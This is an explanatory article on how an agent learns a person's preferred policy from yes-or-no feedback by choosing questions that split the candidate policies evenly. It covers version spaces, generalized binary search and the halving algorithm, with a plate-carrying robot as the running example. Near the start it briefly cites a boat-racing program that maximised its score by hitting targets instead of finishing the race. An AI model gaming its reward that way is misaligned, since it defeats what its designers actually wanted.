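# Choosing actions that split the candidate policies in half when learning from yes-or-no human feedback

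## Learning a policy from yes-or-no feedback

A robot or computer program can learn what a person wants from a small number of yes-or-no answers by repeatedly splitting the candidate policies in half. The candidate policies are the ways of behaving that the person might have in mind. The program picks an action that is right under about half of them and wrong under the others. The person judges the action, and the program removes every policy that the judgement contradicts. It then repeats the process with the remaining policies.

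In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by acting and observing the effects. Usually a designer writes a reward function, which gives each action in each situation a numerical score, and the program learns to maximise its total score. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, point out that in complex applications the designer would have to foresee every obstacle the program could meet. They cite a program that drove a boat in a race and earned its best score by hitting targets along the track instead of heading for the finish. Yes-or-no feedback offers a way round this difficulty, because people who could not have written the right reward function can often still recognise a wrong action.

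### The terms, and a robot that carries plates

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) uses a household robot in a new home as a running example, because even a well-trained robot has to learn where its new owners keep things and what they cannot stand. The robot is the *agent*, which acts and learns. A *situation* (a "state" in the technical literature) is what the agent faces at a given moment, such as a stack of clean plates on the counter. An *action* is something the agent can do in that situation, as small as turning one joint or as large as taking the whole stack to the cupboard.

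A *policy* is a rule that determines which action the agent takes in each situation. For example, part of the robot's policy might be to put plates in the left cupboard and glasses in the right. On its first day, the robot cannot know which policy its owners want, but it can keep a list of possible ones, called *candidate policies*. The *evaluator* is the person who answers the agent's questions, or a model standing in for that person. *Binary feedback* is an answer with two possible values, such as "right" and "wrong".

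Now suppose the robot can carry plates at any of seventeen speeds, numbered from 1, the slowest, to 17. The owner's limit, the highest speed they find acceptable, is somewhere in that range. The robot has sixteen candidate policies, one for each limit from 1 to 16, and each policy is to carry the plates at that limit. The robot moves at some speed, and the owner says "acceptable" or "not acceptable".

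Every candidate implies an answer to every such trial. If the true limit is *k*, the owner will call speed *s* acceptable when *s* ≤ *k* and not acceptable when *s* > *k*. Each speed therefore divides the sixteen candidates into two groups:

| Speed tried | Limits that predict "acceptable" | Limits that predict "not acceptable" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 16 (sixteen candidates) | none |
| 2 | 2 to 16 (fifteen) | 1 (one) |
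| 5 | 5 to 16 (twelve) | 1 to 4 (four) |
| 9 | 9 to 16 (eight) | 1 to 8 (eight) |
| 16 | 16 (one) | 1 to 15 (fifteen) |
| 17 | none | 1 to 16 (sixteen) |

The owner's answer eliminates one of the two groups. If the robot moves at speed 5 and the owner says "acceptable", limits 1 to 4 drop out and twelve candidates remain. If it then moves at speed 12 and the owner says "not acceptable", limits 12 to 16 drop out too, which leaves the seven from 5 to 11. The robot would learn nothing from moving at speed 1 or 17, since speed 1 is within every candidate limit and speed 17 is above them all.

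The surviving set is called the *version space*, a term from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. His paper *Version Spaces* (1977) described a program that learned rules from positive and negative examples. The program kept track of all the rules that fitted the examples so far and discarded those that conflicted with each new one. Because it never settled on a single rule, it never had to backtrack. Mitchell applied the approach to Meta-DENDRAL, a system that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy. If the candidates have a natural order, such a program does not need to list the whole set. For the plate-carrying robot, it can store just the highest speed the owner has accepted and the lowest the owner has refused.

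How much the robot learns from each answer depends on which policies are on the list. The answer "not acceptable" at speed 12 also settled speeds 13 to 16, but only because no candidate on the list permits 13 while forbidding 12. If the robot had started with all 131,072 possible patterns of acceptable and unacceptable speeds, it would have learned nothing about other speeds from an answer about one, and it would have needed seventeen answers. Many systems learn in roughly this piecemeal way. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi note that when a trainer labels an action "bad", the usual response is to remove that action from the options in that one situation. Eliminating whole policies gives more information from the same label, provided that the right policy is on the list and the answers are reliable.

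### Three kinds of binary question

Metz and colleagues surveyed 141 papers and sorted human feedback along nine dimensions. Two of these matter most for yes-or-no answers: whether the person has observed the behaviour or has to imagine it, and whether the person judges one thing alone or compares two. Together, these dimensions give three questions an agent can ask an evaluator.

After the robot carries the plates at speed 9, the owner is asked, "Was this action right?" A yes means that the limit is 9 or higher, and a no means that it is 8 or lower. Neither answer shows how far the speed was from the limit. This reading assumes that "right" means "a speed I can accept", so the meaning has to be fixed beforehand. If the owner takes it to mean "exactly the speed I want", a yes leaves only one of the sixteen candidates and a no leaves the other fifteen.

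The robot asks *Would this action be right?* about speed 9, which it describes or shows in a simulation without moving any plates. Each answer eliminates the same candidates as before, but the owner now judges an imagined speed. A hypothetical question can also concern anything the agent could do, including things nobody would want to see it try, whereas observed behaviour is limited to what the agent's current policy does.

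*Which of two options is better?* The answer is "the first" or "the second", and neither means that the chosen option is good. Suppose the options are speeds 6 and 12, and the owner wants the plates to arrive as quickly as possible without breaking. An owner with a limit of 12 or more will choose 12, and one with a limit from 6 to 11 will choose 6. For limits 1 to 5, both speeds are too fast, and the candidates as defined make no prediction. The robot can keep those five candidates whatever the answer, or it can assume that people prefer the slower of two speeds that are both too fast. With that assumption, the comparison divides the list exactly as a direct question about speed 12 would, though the direct question doesn't need the assumption.

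The agent has to interpret each answer, and researchers have disagreed about how. TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, is based on the assumption that the trainer has an internal reward function. As *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes it, this function assigns −1, 0 or +1 to each action in each situation, and the agent learns to predict it. MacGlashan and colleagues argued in 2017 that people's feedback instead depends on the policy the agent is following at the time, according to *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration* (2019). *Policy Shaping* (Griffith et al., 2013) treated each piece of feedback as a direct label on the policy, indicating whether the right policy would take that action.

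Eliminating candidates is reliable only if the feedback judges the action itself, as Griffith et al. assumed. In the plates example, an owner who has watched the robot move at speed 15 may call speed 12 "acceptable" but mean only "better than last time". The robot would then delete limits 1 to 11, which may include the true one. Asking about a fixed standard ("could you live with this speed every day?") makes this mistake less likely than asking for a bare "good" or "bad".

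### Taking feedback as it comes, or choosing what to ask

Metz and colleagues call feedback *proactive* when the person volunteers it and *reactive* when the system requests it. Volunteered feedback has some value because people who bother to click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down usually feel strongly, and silence from someone who could have objected may count as consent. But the agent can't choose what the feedback is about. If a plate-carrying robot starts cautiously at speeds 1, 2 and 3 and is told each is acceptable, the three answers eliminate only limits 1 and 2. Trying speed 9 first would have eliminated eight candidate limits with one answer, whether that answer was yes or no.

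To gain this advantage, the examples must be chosen for what their labels would reveal, so requesting labels for a random batch is not enough. In *active learning*, the learner chooses which examples to have labeled. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) illustrates the difference with 400 artificial data points in two overlapping clusters. A standard classifier reached an accuracy of 0.7 when trained on 30 randomly chosen labels, and the same kind of classifier reached 0.9 with 30 labels when it asked about the points it was least sure of. The gain was smaller on real text. When the task was to distinguish newsgroup posts about baseball from posts about hockey, 30 chosen labels gave an accuracy of 0.81, compared with 0.73 for 30 random ones.

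Most agents that people train interactively have left the initiative to the person. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi class 16 of 22 selected systems as passive, five as active and one as both.

### Where the idea came from

The method has no single inventor. Its earliest precursor is the parlour game of twenty questions, which people were playing by the 1780s. A good player asks questions that split the remaining possibilities roughly in half.

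Rényi (1965), in *On the Theory of Random Search*, turned this sort of guessing into a theory of search. A searcher tries to find an unknown point in a finite set by making observations, often with only two possible outcomes. Each observation uses some resources and places the point in some subset. A *predetermined* strategy fixes all the observations in advance, whereas a *sequential* one chooses each based on the results so far, as the robot does when it hears one answer before choosing its next speed. The condition Rényi gave for any strategy to succeed is that, for every pair of points, some observation tells them apart. Limits 8 and 9 differ only in what they predict for speed 9, so a robot that could not move at that speed would never learn which was right. For the same reason, the robot needs all fifteen speeds from 2 to 16 to be available, although a sequential strategy will use only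 a few of them in any one search.

Mitchell's version spaces gave learners a way to track which candidates fit the answers so far, and work on active learning combined this with choosing which questions to ask. In 1988, Dana Angluin studied learners that could make up any example and ask for its label. In the selective sampling of Cohn and colleagues (1994), the learner draws real examples and asks only about those in a region of uncertainty. Settles describes one principled way to define that region, as the examples on which at least two members of the version space disagree. Answers can also come from experiments instead of people. Settles reports that a "robot scientist" from 2004 chose and ran its own yeast experiments, at a hundredth of the cost of randomly generated ones.

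Research on training agents from human approval began separately. One of the earliest such agents was Cobot, a software agent whose reward function many users built together, and TAMER followed some years later. More recent papers combine the two lines of research. *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation* (2022) treats learning from comparisons as a version of a guessing game, studied by Rényi and later by Stanisław Ulam, in which some answers may be false. In *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025), the learner keeps a set of possible reward models, which score behaviour as a person would, and each batch of human preferences removes part of the set.

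### Why human answers are worth choosing

Some labels take no extra work to collect. Settles gives the example of people who flag spam for their own convenience. A learner with a steady supply of these flags has little need to select which emails get labeled. But marking the individual sounds in a speech recording can take 400 times as long as the recording itself, or nearly seven hours for one minute of speech.

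Feedback on an agent's behaviour is also hard to reuse, as the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano explained in *Efficient feedback*, a note on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. A set of labelled photographs can train one image classifier after another, but judgements of behaviour concern what one particular system did. A different system, or the same system after further training, produces different outputs and gets into different situations, so people have to keep supplying new judgements. Christiano considered this need for new feedback an obstacle to research on controlling AI, since several of the approaches he found promising rely on frequent human involvement.

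The argument applies most strongly to ratings of particular outputs. An answer that narrows a fixed list of candidates stays useful for longer, because "the limit is at least 5" remains true however the robot's movements change. The robot still has to get that answer from a person, and the remedies Christiano lists include active learning and training a second model, a reward model, to predict the person's ratings. Christiano also saw an advantage in comparisons over scores. As a system improves, people want to judge it more strictly, so they would have to keep adjusting a scale of scores, but they can say which output is better however skilled the system is.

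In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017), contractors compared pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, taking three to five seconds per pair on average. Each task required several hundred to several thousand comparisons, or between 30 minutes and five hours of a person's time. Basic reinforcement learning can need millions of trials to find a good policy, and judging just one million at three seconds each would take a person more than 800 hours. The agents in these experiments learned from a reward model instead, so the contractors only had to make the comparisons used to train it.

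## Why an even split of the candidates is the best question

Moving at speed 9 divides the robot's sixteen candidate limits into eight and eight, while moving at speed 2 divides them into fifteen and one. The even split is the better question because its answer carries more information and leaves fewer candidates, both on average and in the worst case. The argument assumes that the right policy is on the list, that the evaluator always answers correctly and, for now, that all the candidates are equally likely.

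### Three ways to measure a split

Let *p* be the fraction of the remaining candidates that predict "yes" to a question. The evaluator says yes with probability *p* and no with probability 1 − *p*. A yes leaves a fraction *p* of the candidates, and a no leaves 1 − *p*.

In information theory, an answer that had probability *q* carries log₂(1/*q*) bits. An answer with a one-in-two chance carries 1 bit, and one with a one-in-four chance carries 2. Averaging over yes and no gives the expected information gain:

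H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Freund, Seung and colleagues derive the same formula from the version space in *Information, prediction, and query by committee*. They define the gain from an answer as the logarithm of the version space's probability before the answer divided by its probability after. A yes multiplies this probability by *p*, so the gain is again log₂(1/*p*). The slope of H is log₂((1 − *p*)/*p*), which is positive below *p* = 1/2 and negative above it, so H peaks at an even split, where it equals 1 bit.

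With probability *p* the answer leaves a fraction *p* of the candidates, and with probability 1 − *p* it leaves a fraction 1 − *p*, so the expected surviving fraction is *p*² + (1 − *p*)². This equals 1/2 + 2(*p* − 1/2)², which is smallest, at one half, when *p* = 1/2. Dasgupta's *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy* uses the complement, 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is the expected fraction of candidates that the answer removes.

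In the worst case, the larger group survives, so the surviving fraction is max(*p*, 1 − *p*), which is also smallest at *p* = 1/2.

| Split | Information in the answer | Expected surviving fraction | Worst-case surviving fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 1 bit | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 80/20 | 0.72 bits | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| 99/1 | 0.08 bits | 0.98 | 0.99 |

A very uneven question usually yields little information. In a 99/1 split, the unlikely answer gives 6.6 bits and leaves one candidate in a hundred, but it has only a 1% chance of occurring. The likely answer gives about 0.014 bits. If the larger group survives every time, an agent needs 69 answers to cut its list by at least half with 99/1 questions, four with 80/20 questions, and one with a 50/50 question.

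Each measure depends only on how far *p* is from one half, and each gets worse as that distance grows. All three therefore rank yes-or-no questions in the same order, so the agent doesn't have to choose between them. The measures can disagree when a question has three or more possible answers. For example, a question that divides the candidates 50/25/25 carries more information than one that divides them 45/45/10, but it leaves more candidates in the worst case.

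### The fewest answers that can be enough

Suppose an agent can always find the right policy among *N* candidates within *k* answers. Each question it asks depends only on the answers so far, so a sequence of *k* yeses and noes determines everything the agent does. There are 2ᵏ such sequences. If two candidates led to the same sequence, the agent would settle on the same policy for both, which would be wrong in one case. Every candidate therefore needs its own sequence, so 2ᵏ ≥ *N*, or *k* ≥ log₂ *N*.

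Identifying the right policy among sixteen candidates takes at least four yes-or-no answers in the worst case. A thousand candidates take at least ten, and a million take at least twenty. Doubling the number of candidates adds only one answer. These minimums apply to every strategy, including one that plans its questions far ahead.

*Binary Classification*, the lecture notes by Jamieson, Erion and colleagues (2018), argues that a yes-or-no answer reveals at most 1 bit, while singling out one of *N* candidates takes log₂ *N* bits. The notes take this as a reason to expect a strategy that needs only log₂ *N* answers, but the argument shows only that fewer cannot be enough. Whether log₂ *N* answers are enough depends on the questions available.

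Even splits also don't make learning fast if the list of candidates is too long. The robot has seventeen speeds (1 to 17), so a list of every possible pattern of acceptable and unacceptable speeds holds 2¹⁷ patterns. Each new speed the robot tries splits that list exactly in half, but it still needs seventeen answers to narrow the list to one pattern.

### Generalized binary search

*Generalized binary search* is the procedure that always asks the question with the most even split. Other names for it are the "splitting algorithm" and "maximal shrinkage", according to *Generalized Binary Search For Split-Neighborly Problems* (2018), which cites work on the method from as early as 1974. In the form given by Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, it runs as follows:

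1. Start with the full list of candidates.
2. For each available question, count the remaining candidates that predict yes and those that predict no.
3. Ask the question for which the two counts are closest.
4. Remove every candidate whose prediction differs from the answer.
5. If more than one candidate remains, return to step 2. Otherwise, stop with the one that is left.

Nowak writes a yes prediction as +1 and a no prediction as −1. Step 3 then means choosing the question whose predictions have the sum closest to zero.

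Suppose the owner's true limit is 11. The search goes like this:

| Candidates before | Speed tried | Owner's answer | Candidates after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 9 | acceptable | 9 to 16 |
| 9 to 16 | 13 | not acceptable | 9 to 12 |
| 9 to 12 | 11 | acceptable | 11 and 12 |
| 11 and 12 | 12 | not acceptable | 11 |

Any other limit also takes exactly four answers, because the list always shrinks from sixteen to eight, four, two and one. Four is the lower bound for sixteen candidates, so no strategy has a better worst case. A robot that started at speed 2 and went up one step at a time until the owner objected would need up to fifteen answers, and 8.4 on average.

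The answers also encode the limit. With "acceptable" as 1 and "not acceptable" as 0, they read 1010, which is ten in binary, one less than the limit. Nowak points out in *Generalized Binary Search* that this happens whenever the number of evenly spaced thresholds is a power of two, because each answer supplies one binary digit of the threshold's position. For other numbers of thresholds, the search can take slightly more questions than log₂ of that number. The worst step comes when three candidates remain, since the best question separates one from the other two and may remove only a third of the list. Even so, finding a whole number from 1 to 100 takes at most seven answers, close to log₂ 100, which is about 6.6.

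The procedure looks only one question ahead. Planning the whole tree of questions would sometimes be better, but Hyafil and Rivest proved that finding the best tree is NP-complete, so there is no known fast method that works in general. Looking one question ahead works as well as planning the whole tree for speed limits, but it can do much worse when no question splits the candidates evenly.

### The halving algorithm

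A learner cannot always choose its questions. Suppose the owner sets the speed for each trip, and the robot has to predict beforehand whether the owner will find that speed acceptable. The robot can use the *halving algorithm*, which Littlestone analysed in its modern form in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (1988). Littlestone traced the idea to Barzdin and Freivald (1972), to Mitchell's work on version spaces and to Angluin (1987).

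For each new example, the algorithm predicts what most of the remaining candidates predict, and it may go either way on a tie. It then learns the correct answer and removes every candidate that got the example wrong. If the owner sets speed 5, twelve of the sixteen limits predict "acceptable", so the robot does too. Those twelve remain if the prediction is correct, and only limits 1 to 4 remain if it is wrong.

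The algorithm makes at most log₂ *N* mistakes. Whenever its prediction is wrong, at least half of the remaining candidates made the same wrong prediction, and the algorithm removes them all. It never removes the right policy, so at least one candidate always remains. A list of *N* candidates can shrink by half at most log₂ *N* times before only one is left. The algorithm may also remove candidates after a correct prediction, but this doesn't raise the limit on mistakes.

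This bound holds for any examples in any order, even if an adversary picks them. But mistakes can still happen late, since the owner might ask for speed 1 every day for a year before trying speed 9. The bound also holds if the learner updates its list only after mistakes, so the owner needs to give feedback only when the robot is wrong.

Generalized binary search and the halving algorithm keep the same list of candidates and remove them in the same way. The halving algorithm predicts on the examples it is given, and it makes a limited number of mistakes however many examples it sees. Generalized binary search instead picks the examples on which the candidates' vote is as close to tied as possible, aiming to keep down the number of answers it needs.

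The halving algorithm is most likely to err when the vote is tied. Littlestone used thresholds like the speed limits to show that some lists force log₂ *N* mistakes. With sixteen limits, an adversary presents speed 9, declares the robot's prediction wrong whatever it is, and does the same in the middle of the half that remains, until the robot has made four mistakes. Generalized binary search would choose the same speeds. When the vote is tied, the learner has only an even chance of predicting correctly, and for the same reason the answer provides a full bit of information. An agent that asks questions by acting will therefore often act wrongly while it learns, which matters if wrong actions do serious harm.

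A learner that makes few mistakes may still need many questions. In another of Littlestone's examples, each candidate gives yes for one item and no for all others. Suppose the robot has to learn which one of 1,024 cupboards is for plates. The majority prediction is no for every cupboard until at most two candidates remain. The halving algorithm therefore makes at most one mistake, although the general bound allows ten. But a robot that chose its own questions, asking about one cupboard at a time, might need 1,023 answers.

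The majority vote isn't always the best way to predict, either, because the size of a group is only a rough guide to how hard it will be to find the right candidate in it. Littlestone constructed nine candidates, of which five predict no on a certain example and four predict yes. Each of the five predicts yes on a different example, so an adversary can force only one more mistake among them. The four give every possible combination of answers to two further examples, so an adversary can force two more. The halving algorithm follows the five and can make three mistakes in all. Littlestone's "standard optimal algorithm" compares how many mistakes an adversary could still force within each group, so it follows the four and never makes more than two.

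Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, applied the majority vote to whole rules. The learner proposes a complete rule, and the teacher either accepts it or points out a case it gets wrong. If the proposal agrees with the majority on every case, each counterexample removes at least half of the list, so about log₂ *N* proposals are enough. However, this majority proposal may not match any candidate on the list, and a learner that can propose only rules from the list may need *N* − 1 proposals.

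### When only one of many actions is right

The log₂ *N* bound depends on there being only two possible predictions, but a policy often has to choose among many actions. Suppose each situation has *A* possible actions, only one of which is right, and the evaluator says only "right" or "wrong". The agent takes the action that the most candidates recommend, which may be as few as 1/*A* of them. If that action is wrong, the agent can remove only the candidates that recommended it. All the others remain, even though they disagree with one another.

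After *m* mistakes, at most *N*(1 − 1/*A*)ᵐ candidates remain. Since at least one candidate always remains and 1 − 1/*A* ≤ e^(−1/*A*), we have 1 ≤ *N*e^(−*m*/*A*), so *m* ≤ *A* ln *N*.

With a million candidates and ten actions, this allows 138 mistakes. If there were only two possible predictions, the halving algorithm would make at most 19. In *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification*, Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2024) tighten the bound to *A* ln(*N*/*A*) + *A* − 1, or 124 here, by noting that the last *A* candidates can cause at most *A* − 1 mistakes. They also prove that the number of actions affects how many mistakes are unavoidable. With three or more actions, an adversary can divide the surviving candidates as evenly as possible among the actions and call every choice wrong, which forces at least (*A*/2 − 1) ln(*N*/*A*) mistakes, or about 46 here, on any learner that does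 not randomise. Filmus and colleagues show that a learner that picks its actions with suitable probabilities can keep the expected number of mistakes to *A* log_*A* *N*, or 60 here.

The learner makes extra mistakes because "wrong" doesn't identify the right action. If the evaluator names the right action after each mistake, the log₂ *N* bound holds again. The learner chose the most popular action, so the candidates that recommended the right action cannot outnumber those that recommended the wrong one, and at most half of the list survives each mistake.

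An agent can also avoid the problem by asking about a property that many actions share. The robot needs four answers if the owner takes "right" to mean "a speed I can accept", but may need fifteen if the owner takes it to mean "exactly the speed I want", because each "wrong" then removes only one limit.

### Candidates that are not equally likely

The robot's manufacturer may know from earlier customers that some limits are more common than others. It can then give each candidate a *prior probability*, which is its probability before the owner answers any questions. The three measures stay the same, except that *p* is now a share of the remaining probability instead of a share of the candidates. The best question splits the remaining probability most evenly. *Comparison-Based Learning with Rank Nets* (2012) uses this version of the rule to search for an object in a collection by comparing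 pairs.

Suppose limits 5 and 6 each have a probability of 1/4, limits 1 to 4 share another 1/4 equally, and limits 7 to 16 share the last 1/4 equally. Speed 9 would still divide the candidates eight and eight, but the owner would refuse it 80% of the time. Speed 6 divides the probability exactly in half. If the owner accepts it, the robot tries speed 7, and if not, it tries speed 5. Two answers are enough to identify limit 5 or 6. Identifying one of limits 1 to 4 takes four answers, and identifying one of limits 7 to 16 takes five or six.

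The search that uses the weights takes 3.35 answers on average, compared with four for the search that ignores them. The average can't be lower than the total uncertainty in the prior, which is 3.33 bits, so a better search could save only about 0.02 answers. However, the worst case is six answers instead of four. If the owner cares more about avoiding long searches than about a low average, the robot would do better to ignore the weights and split the candidates by number.

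The halving algorithm also works with weighted candidates. If it predicts the answer with more total weight, each mistake removes at least half of the remaining weight. A correct policy that started with weight *w* keeps that weight, so the algorithm makes at most log₂(1/*w*) mistakes. That is two for limit 5 and five for limit 16.

Splitting the weight evenly can still be a poor strategy when the weights are very unequal. Dasgupta proved that the average number of answers is at most 4 ln(1/*w*) times that of the best possible strategy, where *w* is now the smallest weight on the list. For the plates, this limit is almost fifteen times the best average, far more than the search actually takes. But in one of Dasgupta's examples, the list has 41 candidates with weights ranging from a half to less than one in a million. The best strategy takes fewer than three answers on average, while always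 choosing the most even split takes at least ten.

The agent removes a candidate only when an answer contradicts it, so a mistaken prior leads to extra questions but never to the loss of the right policy. This guarantee no longer holds if the agent stops early because most of the remaining weight is on candidates that prescribe the same actions. Dasgupta notes that stopping then is legitimate only if the prior describes the real probabilities.

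### Candidates described by continuous parameters

If the speed limit can be any number between 0 and 1, there are infinitely many candidates, so counting them doesn't help. The agent can instead measure the length of the interval that contains the surviving limits and try the speed at its midpoint. With two parameters it would measure an area, and with more, a volume. Splitting the volume in half is the same as splitting the weight in half when the prior is spread evenly over the parameters.

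Freund and colleagues analyse the one-parameter case as the "high-low game". Each question at the midpoint halves the interval, so after *m* answers its length is 2⁻ᵐ. The search never narrows to a single candidate, but the error soon becomes small. If the robot picks a limit at random from the surviving interval, the chance that it misjudges a randomly chosen speed is one third of the interval's length. After ten answers, that is about one in 3,000. If the robot instead asks about randomly chosen speeds, the error falls only in proportion to 1/*m*.

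The choice of parameter affects what counts as half. Suppose the plates travel 3 metres and the speed limit is between 0.5 and 1.5 metres per second. The middle speed is 1 metre per second. But the robot could equally well describe the candidates by trip time, which ranges from 2 to 6 seconds. The middle time is 4 seconds, which corresponds to 0.75 metres per second. Either speed can be the right place to start, depending on whether the manufacturer thinks speeds or times are evenly spread. Measuring volume therefore still requires a prior.

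Volume can also shrink without the agent's behaviour getting much better. Freund and colleagues show this with an example of two high-low games played at once. Suppose the robot has separate limits for plates and glasses, each between 0 and 1, and carries both equally often. The surviving candidates form a rectangle. If the robot asks only about plates, every answer halves the area and gives a full bit of information, but the robot learns nothing about glasses. After ten answers, it still misjudges about one trip in six. If it instead asks five questions about each, the area ends up the same, but it misjudges only about one trip in a hundred.

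## When no available action divides the candidates evenly

Suppose the household robot has to load the dishwasher. One of its owner's sixteen dishes isn't dishwasher-safe, and the robot doesn't know which. It has sixteen candidate policies, each leaving out a different dish. If it asks whether a particular dish is safe to wash, fifteen candidates predict yes and one predicts no. The likely answer is yes, which eliminates only one candidate.

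The order in which the robot asks about the dishes makes no difference, because nothing distinguishes them until the owner rejects one. The first answer provides only 0.34 bits of information. The robot needs 8.4 answers on average and may need fifteen, compared with four for the sixteen candidate speed limits.

The robot can get back to four questions by asking about eight dishes at once: "Are all of these safe to wash?" Either answer leaves eight candidates, and the next three questions cover four dishes, then two, then one. As Nowak notes, a learner that can ask whether the right candidate belongs to any group can always halve its list. An agent that asks by acting seldom has that freedom, since its questions are limited to the actions available to it. Generalized binary search picks the available question that splits the candidates most evenly, but that split may still be very uneven.

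### Conditions that guarantee a fairly even split

Nowak identified two properties of the candidates and questions that together keep the number of answers close to log₂ *N*. One is balance. Let *h*(*x*) be candidate *h*'s prediction for question *x*, with yes as +1 and no as −1, as before. If the robot draws its questions at random, with probability *P*(*x*) for question *x*, the average of a candidate's predictions is Σ *h*(*x*)*P*(*x*). This is 0 for a candidate that predicts yes half the time, and +1 or −1 for a candidate that always predicts the same answer. The *coherence parameter* is

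*c*\* = min_*P* max_*h* |Σ *h*(*x*)*P*(*x*)|

*c*\* comes from the mixture of questions that makes the most one-sided candidate as balanced as possible. Its value is how one-sided that candidate still is, from 0 (perfectly balanced) to 1.

The other property is how gradually the predictions change from one question to the next. Two questions are *k-neighbours* if at most *k* candidates predict different answers to them. A problem is *k-neighbourly* if a chain of *k*-neighbours connects every pair of questions.

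With these properties, very uneven splits are unavoidable only when the list of remaining candidates is short. Suppose *n* candidates remain, and let each question's total be the sum of their predictions, so that a total of 0 means an even split. For any positive number *c* that is at least *c*\* and less than 1, the average total over the balanced mixture lies between −*cn* and *cn*. If some question's total is in that range, its larger group holds at most (1 + *c*)/2 of the list. Otherwise, one question has a total above the range and another has a total below it, so the total must jump by more than 2*cn* in one step somewhere along the chain between them. But a step changes at most *k* predictions, which moves the total by at most 2*k*, so *n* must be less than *k*/*c*.

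With the best choice of *c*, generalized binary search needs at most log *N* / log(1/λ) answers, rounded up, where

λ = max{(1 + *c*\*)/2, (*k* + 1)/(*k* + 2)}

Each answer leaves at most a fraction λ of the list, so the number of answers grows with log *N* as long as λ doesn't approach 1 as the list gets longer. The robot can follow the rule without knowing *c*\* or *k*.

### Speed limits, ranges and straight lines

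The speed limits have both properties. Under every candidate limit, speed 1 is acceptable and speed 17 is not, so an equal mixture of these two questions gives *c*\* = 0. Every pair of adjacent speeds are 1-neighbours because only one limit separates them, as limit 8 separates speeds 8 and 9. This gives λ = 2/3 and a bound of seven answers for sixteen limits, though the search takes only four. Asking about speed 1 or speed 17 rules out no limits, but their opposite totals guarantee that some speed between them is a good question.

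The dishes lack balance because even under the best mixture, which gives every dish equal weight, each candidate predicts "safe" for fifteen of the sixteen dishes. This gives *c*\* = 15/16 − 1/16 = 7/8. For *N* dishes, *c*\* is 1 − 2/*N*, which approaches 1 as *N* grows. Nowak's version of this example uses disjoint intervals on a line, where each candidate predicts yes inside its own interval and no everywhere else. No strategy can do much better there than trying the intervals one by one.

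Wide intervals are much easier. Suppose the robot has to learn which water temperatures the owner accepts, and each candidate is a range covering between a quarter and three quarters of the dial. A temperature chosen at random has a 25% to 75% chance of falling inside any given range, so *c*\* is at most 1/2 however many candidates there are.

A *linear separator* is a rule with a straight boundary. For example, the owner's tolerance might depend on both the weight of a stack of plates and how fast the robot carries it. Each candidate then has a line on a chart of weight against speed, with acceptable trips on one side. If the robot can ask about any point on an unlimited chart, *c*\* is 0, because each line cuts a large enough disc almost exactly in half. Crossing one line changes one candidate's prediction, so *k* is 1. Nowak's bound is then about 1.7 log₂ *N*, and it stays the same when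 the rules use more than two measurements.

Limits on the measurements can prevent this. If each of *d* measurements must lie between −1 and 1, the points form a box with 2ᵈ corners, and a boundary may cut off a single corner. With ten measurements there are 1,024 corners, and finding the right one is the same problem as in the dishwasher example. Boundaries through the centre of the box avoid this problem because each has half the corners on either side.

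The table applies Nowak's formula to 1,000 candidates, for which no strategy can guarantee success with fewer than ten answers:

| Candidates | *c*\* | *k* | Bound on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limits | 0 | 1 | 18 |
| Ranges covering 25% to 75% of a dial | at most 0.5 | 1 | 25 |
| Straight boundaries, any point allowed | 0 | 1 | 18 |
| Straight boundaries, ten limited measurements | at most 0.998 | 1 | 7,071 |
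| One unsafe dish among 1,000 | 0.998 | 2 | 6,905 |

Since every useful question removes at least one candidate, 999 answers are always enough. The two bounds in the thousands therefore guarantee nothing.

### Choosing from a fixed set of questions

A robot may have to choose among situations that arise, rather than inventing the one that would best split its list of candidates. Dasgupta shows how many questions this can require, using *m* points around a circle and candidates that separate them with a straight line. A line can cut off any single point, so if the correct answer is no for every point, the robot has to ask about all *m*, because any point it hasn't asked about could be the only yes. Even if the robot accepts a rule that is wrong about *k* points, a similar example still forces it to ask about roughly *m*/*k*.

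The average number of answers needed can be far lower than the worst case. If every way of dividing the circle is equally likely, Dasgupta's robot needs only about log *m* answers on average, because most lines leave many points on both sides. Once the robot has found a yes and a no, it can locate the two boundaries by binary search. But if the list consists of every candidate that predicts yes for exactly *d* of the *m* points, where *d* is at least 2 and at most half of *m*, any strategy needs at least *m*/8 answers even on average.

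In *Generalized Binary Search For Split-Neighborly Problems*, Mussmann and Liang make the circle case workable by excluding lines that divide the points too unevenly. Their points are the corners of a convex polygon, and every candidate must leave at least a quarter of the points on each side. With 100 points, this gives 5,100 candidates. Nowak's bound is too loose to help here, because even adjacent points can differ for 51 or more candidates. With *k* that large, the bound is about 450 answers, though asking about every point would take only 100.

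Mussmann and Liang therefore replace the neighbourly condition with a weaker one, which they call *split-neighbourly*. Two neighbouring questions may differ for any number of candidates, as long as the robot can split up those that predict no to one question and yes to its neighbour. For every group of two or more of these candidates, some available question must put at least a fraction α of the group on each side. On the polygon, these candidates form an ordered sequence with the other points interleaved, much like speed limits, so α is 1/3. Each answer then removes at least a fifth of the list, and about 38 answers are enough.

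A similar result holds for rules of the form "no if the item has any of these features". With such rules, the robot can ask about a group of features by asking about one dish that has them all. Suppose dishes can have 100 features, such as a gold rim or a wooden handle, and one or two of these each make a dish unsafe. There are then 5,050 candidates. Testing the features separately could take 100 answers, but about 38 are enough if the robot can ask about a dish with any combination of features. The drawback is that some of these dishes would be very strange.

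### How close the even split comes to the best plan

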